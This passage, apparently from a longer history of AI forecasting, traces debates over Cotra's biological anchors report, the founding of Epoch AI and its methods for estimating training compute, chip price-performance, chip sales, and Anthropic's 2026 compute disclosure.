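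In the dialogue, an imagined representative of Open Philanthropy replies that the model already includes algorithmic progress, and that its forecast can serve as a soft upper bound because new methods would only bring the date forward. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, published his own response the same month, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021). He argued that most of the criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make about how people would develop transformative AI. He conceded that the report gave people who expected transformative AI soon for unrelated reasons no argument for changing their minds.

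Yudkowsky was right that the anchors are weak evidence about how much compute AI needs. Even a thousandfold error in that estimate, though, would change the forecast date by less than eight years in the simplified calculation. But a method that needed a billion times less compute would bring the date forward by more than two decades, and nothing in the biology rules out such a method.

### A bound instead of a best guess

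Karnofsky had already explained how he interpreted the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. One reader had praised Cotra's framework as the equivalent of a climate model and suggested that everyone should derive their timelines from some version of it. Karnofsky thought the comparison was wrong because climate models are meant to include every major factor that affects temperature, whereas Cotra's model left out factors that were almost certain to matter.

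He accepted several specific weaknesses:

- Developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI through one enormous training run. Karnofsky expected many narrower systems to spread through the economy and gradually become more general.
- Compute was probably not the only major obstacle. Developers also needed researchers, experiments, and some way to give an AI system a huge number of attempts at the important tasks.
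- A breakthrough in algorithms could bring the date much closer, and tasks that no amount of trial and error can teach could push it much further away.

He still thought the calculation showed which dates would be surprising. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford about the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve other problems. By 2100, she projected, they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had done.

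| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he considered reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

These ranges are wide enough to include most opinions in the debate. They also depend on judgement as well as calculation. Karnofsky expected plentiful compute because of Cotra's model, but he used his own judgement to choose a probability. He said he would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060, which on most subjects would mean a probability of 60–65%. He lowered it to 50% because he thought such an unusual claim carried a burden of proof.

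### Dependence on a few trends

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a different objection, that the conclusion of Cotra's long and detailed report depended mainly on whether computing would keep getting cheaper. If it gets cheaper for long enough, developers will be able to afford almost any amount of training compute, including enough to repeat evolution. On nostalgebraist's reading, the model gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100 with Cotra's hardware forecast, 52% if hardware improved by somewhat less than a thousandfold, and 34% if it didn't improve further.

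One reply was that a forecast of this kind has to behave this way. Cotra had spread the possible requirements over about 20 orders of magnitude, so three more orders of magnitude of affordable compute should add roughly three-twentieths of the probability. Alexander added that every forecast rests on background assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out what follows from them.

Despite both replies, a reader could still mistake the report's length for evidence about its most important numbers. Nostalgebraist also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, though he approved of her openness about it.

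Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Epoch AI, identified a related flaw in 2022. Cotra had used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for how quickly prices fell and algorithms improved. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident. If these rates had also been distributions, the chance of very early dates would have been higher, and a sensitivity test could have shown how much the rates mattered.

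### A forecast without a compute requirement

Tom Davidson, one of Cotra's colleagues, avoided the question of how much compute AI needs. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative Priors*, forecast AGI, which he defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human for no more money. He treated AI research since 1956 as a series of attempts that had so far failed, and asked how likely the next attempt was to succeed. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in m, and n years have passed without success, then

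chance of success in the next year = 1 / (m + n)

With m = 300 and 64 failed years by 2020, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. Davidson also measured attempts in researchers' work and in compute instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years contained more attempts and the probabilities were higher. His overall estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8%.

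Epoch AI later began a series on quantitative forecasts by explaining this model and Cotra's. Davidson's method makes no comparisons to the brain, so Yudkowsky's objection to such comparisons does not apply to it. But its answer depends heavily on the choice of m, which no measurement can settle, and on what counts as an attempt.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040 in August 2022. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15%, and a 60% chance by 2050. She listed her reasons for expecting it sooner roughly in order of importance:

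- **A lower bar.** She had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research. If human researchers needed ten years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times faster would cut this to one.
- **Shorter horizons.** She had thought a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which might require training on long tasks. AI that speeds up AI research might not need this ability.
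- **A larger language model as an anchor.** She gave explicit weight to the possibility that scaling up something like GPT-3 to roughly brain size would suffice, with a horizon of about one second.
- **Feedback from investment.** Profitable AI products could attract more money for research on chips and algorithms, so past trends might speed up.

She also moved her forecast earlier because deep learning had continued to progress and some benchmark results were unexpectedly good. Finally, she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been nearly ten times too low.

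That last change was the only one that directly corrected a measured starting value, and it moves the date in the simplified calculation by about two and a half years. The reasons she ranked highest were that she had changed her mind about what "transformative" requires and how a model could learn it. A commenter disputed the first of these reasons, arguing that AI researchers were often short of compute, so automating their work would not speed up progress many times over.

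Hoffmann and colleagues' new scaling law, by contrast, implied a later date for transformative AI. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters to the power 0.8. Under the new law it grows in direct proportion, so a model of a given size would need more data, and therefore more compute, than she had thought. Some readers found it strange that a more efficient training method should make the forecast later, since developers could still use the old one. It did so only because Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain.

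Readers also noticed that Cotra's probabilities rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, then by only one point a year during the 2040s. She replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low base and could not keep growing that quickly indefinitely. If transformative AI had not arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would find it harder to keep spending more.

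## 2021 to 2022: the founding of Epoch and the reasons for measuring

Cotra's forecast depended heavily on how fast algorithms improved, computing got cheaper and spending grew. In 2020, forecasters had little good data on any of these. A group of volunteers began collecting data on machine-learning models in 2021, and the following year they founded Epoch, now called Epoch AI. Many AI forecasters have since used its measurements.

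### From a spreadsheet to an organisation

Jaime Sevilla started the project in his spare time. He had begun a PhD in artificial intelligence at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and, according to Henshall's TIME profile *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (2024), was stuck at home because of the pandemic. He worked with Pablo Villalobos, who first came across him when Sevilla returned to his old school to give a talk about rationality and AI.

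They began with parameter counts. In *Parameter count of ML systems through time* (Sevilla, 2021), Sevilla asked for volunteers who could spare an hour a week. The only other requirement was the ability to work out a neural network's parameter count from a description of its design. Sevilla explained in a later appeal that volunteers attended weekly meetings, read assigned papers and entered their findings in a spreadsheet.

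By June 2021 the dataset covered 139 systems, the oldest from 1952. Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published it in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (2021) and offered $5 for every mistake found or system added, up to $600 in total. They warned that the data were biased towards academic papers, publications in English and systems they found impressive.

The project was less focused on compute than Sevilla's later accounts suggest. Henshall writes that the two men recorded computing power and training data from the start, but in June 2021 they listed both as things they hoped to add. The group published its data on training compute in February 2022, in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning*. The paper attracted a lot of attention, and Sevilla, who had paused his PhD, looked for funding to continue the work.

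At a retreat in April 2022, the volunteers decided to form an organisation. They chose its name with the help of a Twitter poll. In its founding announcement, Epoch AI listed seven founders: Sevilla, Villalobos, Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Edu Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho. Its advisers included Tom Davidson, who had written one of Open Philanthropy's timeline forecasts, and Neil Thompson, who leads the FutureTech research group at MIT. Rethink Priorities, a larger research organisation, acted as fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on Epoch's behalf and providing administrative support.

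Most of the early money came from Open Philanthropy, which awarded $1.96 million in June 2022 (*Epoch — General Support*, Open Philanthropy, 2022). By the time of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report*, the organisation had 13 staff, many of them part-time. Sevilla already had ties to the funder. He told Hear This Idea that Open Philanthropy had asked him to help develop its AI forecasting models and had funded his side projects.

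### Measurement as a means to better dates

Epoch's founders wanted to find out "when and how" transformative AI would be developed. They planned two kinds of research:

- **Trends.** They would collect data on the previous two decades of machine learning, explain the trends and extrapolate them.
- **Quantitative forecasting models.** They would use methods from economics and statistics to predict when advanced AI would arrive.

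Trend data was meant to supply values for the models, and building the models was meant to show which trends most needed measuring. In the simplified version of Cotra's calculation, for example, using Hernandez and Brown's rate of algorithmic progress instead of her own moved the forecast date six years earlier. Anyone who worked through the model would therefore see that algorithmic progress was worth measuring carefully, and a better measurement would improve the forecast.

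Open Philanthropy, Epoch's main funder, wanted dates because its spending depended on them. In May 2021, Cotra told AXRP that the foundation's most important question was whether there was a good case for a substantial chance ("tens of percent") of transformative AI within 10 to 20 years. If there was, the foundation would spend more on AI risk and could plan around existing institutions and types of model. If transformative AI was at least 30 years away, slower work, such as teaching high school students or trying to influence political parties, would become more attractive.

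Epoch has since broadened its mission. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla described its aim as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI, without mentioning when transformative AI would arrive.

### Reasons the researchers gave at the time

**Existing forecasts relied on numbers that nobody had studied closely.** *Transformative AI and Compute* (Heim, 2021), a series of posts, examined how Cotra's model forecast how much compute would be affordable and suggested ways to forecast the price better. Cotra had called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She encouraged newcomers to the field to work on hardware or algorithmic progress. Heim also quoted Karnofsky, who thought better compute projections could change his views a lot, although he expected them to lead to similar conclusions.

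Later events supported this reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox put Epoch's figures into a later timeline model by Davidson, and this moved the model's date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

However, measuring growth doesn't reveal how much compute transformative AI needs, and Cotra's estimates of that covered about 20 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

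years to gain one order of magnitude = 1 / log₁₀(g)

Growth of 20 orders of magnitude would take about 50 years at the 2.5-fold yearly rate in the simplified version of Cotra's model, or about 19 years at the 12-fold rate implied by Sevilla's 2024 figures, if that rate could last that long. Someone who knew the growth rate exactly could still be wrong about the date by many years.

A forecasting tournament in 2022 also left this part of the problem unsolved, because it produced no forecasts of the compute requirement. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put superforecasters' predictions about hardware costs, spending and algorithmic efficiency into Cotra's model, but had to use her forecasts of the compute requirement. The results differed substantially from hers.

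**Other people can check and correct a measurement.** Unlike a predicted date for AGI, the volunteers' figures could be checked immediately by anyone who looked up the papers in their spreadsheet. The volunteers published their data and paid people to find errors.

Correcting a growth rate can greatly change a forecast. Shortly before the compute trends paper came out, Lohn and Musser (2022) argued in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that developers could not keep increasing training compute as quickly as they had been, because of the cost, the limited supply of AI chips and the difficulty of coordinating very large numbers of processors. They had projected the cost using OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, which would multiply training compute by about 200,000 over five years. The six-month doubling time in the compute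 trends paper would multiply it by about 1,000, which is much easier to afford.

The correction involved judgement too. Sevilla and his co-authors estimated that compute for the largest models was doubling only about every ten months. They had chosen which models belonged in this group by intuition, justified the choice afterwards, and said they weren't confident in the distinction. Readers could see the choice and try a different one, but they couldn't check the underlying figure for any model whose developer had published too little. Even a correct account of past growth would not guarantee that the growth would continue.

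Epoch's founders hoped to give grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers evidence for their decisions. At first, this was another reason to improve date forecasts, because the founders regarded when and how transformative AI would be developed as the main questions for AI strategy. A grantmaker can't use a growth rate alone to decide whether to prepare for 2035 or 2060. That also takes a model, which relies on assumptions about how much compute transformative AI would require.

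### Reasons they gave later

In later interviews, Sevilla talked more about the poor quality of the debate. He told AXRP in 2024 that Epoch was "born out of my frustration" that almost nobody had systematically analysed trends in AI. He wanted people to make decisions based on "facts rather than vibes". Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* gives a similar account of what motivated the volunteers in 2021.

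Sevilla was not alone in this work. The compute trends paper discussed several earlier studies of compute, and he and his coauthors were working with three other projects that collected data on AI models. None of these efforts had as large a dataset, though.

Henshall compared the AI debate to responding to climate change by listening to pundits and chief executives instead of climate scientists. Sevilla told him that Epoch wanted to do for AI what the economist William Nordhaus had done for climate change. Karnofsky had already rejected a similar comparison for Cotra's model because the model left out too much.

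#### Facts that opposing sides can share

By 2025, Sevilla was presenting Epoch as a neutral source of facts. Its staff disagreed about whether advancing AI would benefit society, and the organisation took no position. Hobbhahn left Epoch to found Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, while Besiroglu and three colleagues left to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating work. In Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026), Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI described Epoch as "highly trusted by all camps", at least among people working on federal policy in Washington. Epoch chose to publish this testimonial, so it is weak evidence of how critics see the organisation.

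Sharing data has not brought people's timelines close together. Sevilla's colleagues worked with the same database every day, but in 2024 he told Henshall that their personal forecasts for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution ranged from a decade to a century away. The data may have settled arguments about how fast compute was growing, but people could still disagree widely about what that growth would lead to.

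A neutral source also has to be open about who pays for its work. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch's set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI, and Epoch told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. Sevilla later called this a mistake and promised to tell contributors in future.

#### Information that companies keep to themselves

In his 2025 essay, Sevilla argued that without work like Epoch's, most information about AI would stay with a few people close to the technology, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers would learn only some of it, and later.

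In 2021, Heim asked researchers to publish how much compute they used, on what hardware and at roughly what cost. He thought most of them didn't realise the information was useful, and that it was often hard for them to obtain. By 2024, Sevilla said the leading companies had become more reluctant to share details of their models. He understood why, since the information could help competitors, but he thought the public should have it because so much was at stake.

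Independent estimates are more valuable when a company publishes little about a model, but they are also less accurate, because outsiders have to rely on leaks, guesses about the company's hardware and comparisons with other models. Sevilla said that Epoch's estimates often involved "a lot of guesswork".

#### Laws based on compute

Policymakers later found a use for compute data in regulation. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, both imposed extra requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Heim and Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute was the best available measure for deciding which models deserved closer attention, because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early in a model's life, and outsiders can verify it.

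The threshold in the executive order was 10^26 FLOP. Sevilla suspected that officials had chosen it after looking at Epoch's data, because no model had reached that level but companies might try to within a year. He didn't know whether this was true.

A measure can be good enough for regulators but not for forecasters. Regulators can use compute to select models and then test what those models can do, whereas forecasters have to predict the abilities of models that don't exist yet.

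### Whether researchers measure what is easy to count

One objection to all of this work is that researchers may study compute because they can count it, and neglect more important things that they can't. If forecasters build their models from the available numbers, the results may look precise while leaving out much of what determines how AI affects society. Refining compute estimates also takes time that researchers could use to study which tasks AI can automate or why firms adopt it slowly.

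The researchers' own explanations give this objection some support. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 analysis that algorithms and data were difficult to track but compute was "unusually quantifiable". The compute trends paper called compute the "most readily quantified factor". Sevilla had been more direct about parameter counts, calling them "hardly the most important metric" but "particularly easy to estimate".

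Parameter counts are easy to measure but can mislead. The largest system in the 2021 dataset was a Facebook recommender system with 12 trillion parameters, about 70 times as many as GPT-3, but its size did not make it closer to AGI. Some models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each input, so Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón warned against comparing sizes across different types of system. They said training compute and dataset size were arguably more important, and the group moved on to compute within months.

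Compute is a better measure, but it is also incomplete. In the appendix to his series, Heim pointed out that a chip's advertised speed assumes a perfectly balanced workload. In practice, chips often wait for data from memory or other chips. Garfinkel had already made the more basic criticism that compute data alone should not make anyone much more confident that AGI was near.

The main reply is that compute also matters a lot. In 2021 the volunteers cited Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to explain why they were measuring model size. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* goes further, arguing that the availability of useful compute is the most important factor in AI progress. In 2024, Sevilla called the scale of models one of the best predictors of their performance.

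This is a good answer to the charge that compute is merely convenient, but it doesn't show that forecasters can predict effects on society from performance. Sevilla acknowledged that difficulty in his Hear This Idea interview. He said that exponential increases in inputs had produced only linear improvements on technical measures of performance, so forecasters had to convert inputs into the outcomes they cared about. He was also unsure whether those outcomes would change smoothly or in sudden jumps.

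Epoch has also responded by studying some of the harder questions. Sevilla's colleague David Owen reviewed attempts to predict which economically useful tasks AI would automate first, and found that they all disagreed. This suggests that researchers know less about automation partly because they lack good methods for studying it, not only because they prefer easy numbers. Epoch then started testing models' abilities itself. Even so, in 2024, after Epoch had been publishing compute data for more than two years, Sevilla said that nobody had a good answer to what a model trained with 10^28 FLOP could do.

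### Other groups, and the people who kept estimating dates

Several other organisations contributed to the shift towards measurement. At MIT FutureTech, Thompson had led a 2020 study which concluded that deep learning's demand for computing was growing faster than hardware was improving. Besiroglu had worked in the same group before joining Epoch. Heim, who was also a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, connected measuring compute with proposals for regulating it.

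AI Impacts had measured hardware prices before Epoch existed, and it continued to survey researchers about dates. Sevilla said AI Impacts relied more on surveys and comparisons with other technologies, while Epoch concentrated on data about AI itself.

Open Philanthropy funded both organisations. In June 2022 it gave AI Impacts $364,893, according to its *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022), and gave Epoch more than five times as much. The following year it awarded Epoch $6.9 million and AI Impacts $620,000. These grants show that the foundation was willing to pay for a large measurement programme, but not that it had lost interest in dates, since Epoch was using some of the money to forecast transformative AI and grants also depend on how many people an organisation wants to employ.

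Many of the people who worked on measurement kept estimating dates. Cotra published her revised timeline four months after Epoch was founded, and Davidson later built another model. Epoch's compute-based framework was its author's basis for giving a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, still wants forecasts of when AGI will arrive, as well as measurements. In Epoch's 2025 impact report, Luke Muehlhauser, who directs Coefficient's work on AI governance and policy, called timelines "a key crux" for its AI grantmaking. His team was updating its own timelines analysis and often took the numbers it needed from Epoch's reports. By then, Cotra and Davidson had joined Epoch's board.

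## Counting training compute and chips, 2022 to 2026

To measure how fast training compute is growing, researchers first have to estimate it for individual models. They use updated forms of the two methods that Amodei and Hernandez described in 2018.

### Two ways to estimate a model's training compute

For language models, researchers usually count operations with Kaplan and colleagues' approximation, 6 × parameters × training tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

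The formula works well if the developer publishes both numbers and the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network, so the formula has to use the number of active parameters. If a model activates an eighth of its parameters for each token, using the total would overestimate its compute eightfold. The formula covers only pretraining, so it misses the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning afterwards.

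Outsiders who don't know how many tokens a model was trained on can assume a ratio of tokens to parameters, such as Chinchilla's 20 to 1. Their estimate of training compute then grows with the square of the model's size, so if they think the model is twice as large as it is, they will overestimate its compute fourfold.

The other method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, then at 40% utilisation the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

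Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation. They may also get the peak speed wrong, because it depends on the number format. Many chips do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, so guessing the wrong format doubles or halves the estimate. Even when outsiders know how many chips a developer has, they may not know how many it used for a particular model, or for how long.

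The two methods tend to agree when researchers have enough detail to use both. Epoch AI's three-eras paper of 2022 compared them for a few models, and its researchers expected most of their estimates to be accurate to within a factor of about two. They counted only each model's final training run. Developers often do earlier runs to choose settings such as the learning rate, but many papers don't report them.

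### The three eras

The paper covered 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. Most had to use machine learning, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. They also had to be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations or historical importance. These tests are hard to apply to new work, so Sevilla and his coauthors used their own judgement to choose systems from 2020 onwards.

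The 2022 paper "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months after that. There was no obvious jump in 2010, but starting the second period in 2012, the year of AlexNet, made almost no difference to the result.

The third era began in late 2015 with DeepMind's AlphaGo. From then on, a group of systems built by large companies used 10 to 100 times the compute expected from the existing trend. Compute for this group doubled about every ten months, while compute for other systems kept doubling about every six months.

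OpenAI had reported a doubling time of 3.4 months using only 15 systems. The small sample does not explain the difference, because Epoch AI's larger dataset gives nearly the same answer for the same years:

| Doubling time in months | All systems | Large-scale systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 3.0 (from September 2015) | 4.5 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
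| Whole period | 5.7 | 10.7 (from September 2015) | 5.7 |

Across all systems, training compute grew more slowly over the whole period than in either half, because the fitted line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, well below the 10^21 FLOP where the first line ends. AlphaGo Zero and a few similar systems had pulled up the end of the first line, and most later systems used far less compute.

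Sevilla and his coauthors therefore preferred to treat the large systems separately. They thought OpenAI's trend combined two groups, starting with ordinary systems such as AlexNet and ending with systems that used exceptionally large amounts of compute.

OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time did not last. The researcher Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021 that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero in 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown several hundredfold between the two.

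The evidence for a separate third era is weaker because it depends on which systems the researchers intuitively chose as large. They named 13 systems, including OpenAI Five and DALL-E, that could reasonably have gone in either group. After making their choices, they set a statistical cut-off for the large group. Lowering it expanded the group from 20 systems to 32 but only lengthened its doubling time from 10.3 to 11.6 months. However, this test assumes that there were two groups.

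Their main estimate for the large group used only 16 systems. Its 95% confidence interval, 7.7 to 17.1 months, overlapped with the interval for the other systems, 4.3 to 9.0 months. The researchers acknowledged that the slower growth of the large systems might therefore have been noise.

They also suggested reasons it might be real, including the chip shortage that began in 2020, the difficulty of splitting one model across many chips, and limited budgets. Companies might also have trained large models without publishing them. Money could plausibly explain why such large systems appeared suddenly. One rough estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, far more than the $10 million Carey had assumed, while another put GPT-3 at about $4.6 million.

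### The revision to four- or fivefold growth

Compute that doubles every ten months grows about 2.3-fold a year. By 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so the slower trend for the largest systems had not continued. Later estimates were similar. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and Epoch has estimated about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models.

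| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 well-known systems | 2012 to 2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Three-eras paper, ordinary systems | 2010 to 2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months |
| Three-eras paper, large systems | 2015 to 2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, notable models | since 2010 | 4.1× | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI, frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |

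Comparing two models gives a rough check. Epoch estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, then the largest run it knew of, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, so training compute grew a little over fourfold a year between the two models. If it had doubled every ten months, the increase would have been less than a hundredfold.

Epoch AI also broke down the growth in training compute since 2018, using the models trained with the most compute. Each year, developers used about 1.7 times as many chips and trained for about 1.5 times as long, on chips that were about 1.4 times as fast. Multiplying the unrounded factors gives 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold annual growth that Epoch measured directly, because Epoch didn't have all three figures for every model.

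The factors multiply, so Epoch compared their contributions by taking logarithms:

share of growth = log(one factor) / sum of the logs of all three factors

On this measure, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Utilisation may also have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

Longer runs cannot keep contributing this much. If 90-day runs became 1.5 times as long every year, they would take nearly two years after five years. A competitor could start later than such a run, use better chips and finish first. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold.

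### How much computing a dollar buys

Faster chips save less money if they also cost more, so forecasters track hardware price-performance too. Epoch AI estimates that between 2023 and 2025, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. For each quarter, it calculated

performance per dollar = combined peak performance of all chips sold / total price of all chips sold

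This gives more weight to the chips that buyers spend most on. To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch multiplied the operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers therefore gets the same score in both formats. The 49% does not include developers' gains from switching to shorter numbers.

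At 49% a year, a tenfold improvement takes a little under six years, close to AI Impacts' fastest 2020 estimate of five years. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the price of computation halving every two and a half years, which is an improvement of about 32% a year. The slowdown that worried Grace in 2017 does not appear in these figures for AI chips.

Price-performance improves in bursts, when buyers move to a new generation of chips. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A forecaster with only the first 18 months of data would have thought progress had almost stopped.

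A longer comparison suggests that the 49% rate is not just a result of the years Epoch chose. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, adjusted for inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. Its performance per dollar is therefore about 37 times higher, which is also an increase of about 49% a year over nine years.

Epoch's calculation uses the chips' advertised peak speeds, but developers can get much lower performance. The price also depends on the buyer. Google pays its manufacturing partner for its TPU v6e chips and avoids the large profit margin that Nvidia charges its customers. At that cost, a dollar buys about two and a half times as much performance as the market average at the end of 2025. An outside buyer would probably have paid more for the same chips.

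### From single models to chip sales and data centres

Companies that design chips leave public evidence of how many they sell, even when the developers who buy them publish nothing about their models. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from the company's revenue and chip prices, then uses Nvidia's comments on its quarterly results to divide the total among different chips.

Nvidia's revenue from computing hardware was about $102 billion in its 2025 financial year. If all of that had come from H100 chips at about $28,000 each, the company would have sold about 3.7 million of them. It actually sold a mix of chips, and errors in the assumed prices or proportions carry over into the estimate.

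Epoch AI converts different chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7, for example, does about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. By early 2026, the world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

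The growth rate depends on which chips researchers count and over what period. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, also counted chips from the other major designers and found growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* looked instead at the computing power sold each quarter. This had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

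Quarterly sales are a better guide to the current pace than the total stock is. The stock still includes the chips sold during the 2023 boom, so its growth rate takes longer to reflect a slowdown.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had only recently begun shipping its Rubin chips. Shipments from individual suppliers can also grow unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled in a single quarter in 2026, partly because of a switch to more powerful chips.

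Training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, while chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold. Longer training runs explain most of the gap, since training compute would have grown only about 2.7-fold a year without them. The comparison is rough because the two estimates cover different years, but it suggests that once runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about as fast as chip sales, unless developers use a larger share of the world's chips for single models.

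Researchers also measure individual data centres, because putting more chips on one site makes it easier to train larger models. The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2024, the largest was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them running at 40% utilisation could do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

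That is only what such a site could do, and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI developers. In September 2026, it published *AI Chip Users Documentation*, which describes a method for estimating how much compute each developer uses. The method leaves out chips that a developer's parent company rents to others. It covers research and serving users as well as training, so it does not give the compute for any one model.

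### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's figures for pretraining loss, giving outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to OpenAI, which had published similar figures the month before. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used less than 10^26 FLOP.

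Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote the same day that people outside the company generally overestimated how much compute it used to train Claude, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of the models had used far less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had kept such figures secret for competitive reasons, but McCandlish thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

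A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Buying that many chips at $28,000 each would cost about $0.9 billion. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An outsider estimating the size of Anthropic's training runs from its total spending could easily have guessed far too high.

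One estimator explained where his own figures had probably gone wrong. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. Replying to a post about the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he revised several assumptions:

| | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
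| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilisation | 60–70% | about 40% |
| H100s' worth of compute | 50,000 | 25,000 |

His figures show how errors multiply. The original guess implies 78 trillion training tokens and, using the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The revised guess implies 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter as much. On a logarithmic scale, the smaller model and the lower ratio of tokens to parameters each account for half of the reduction.

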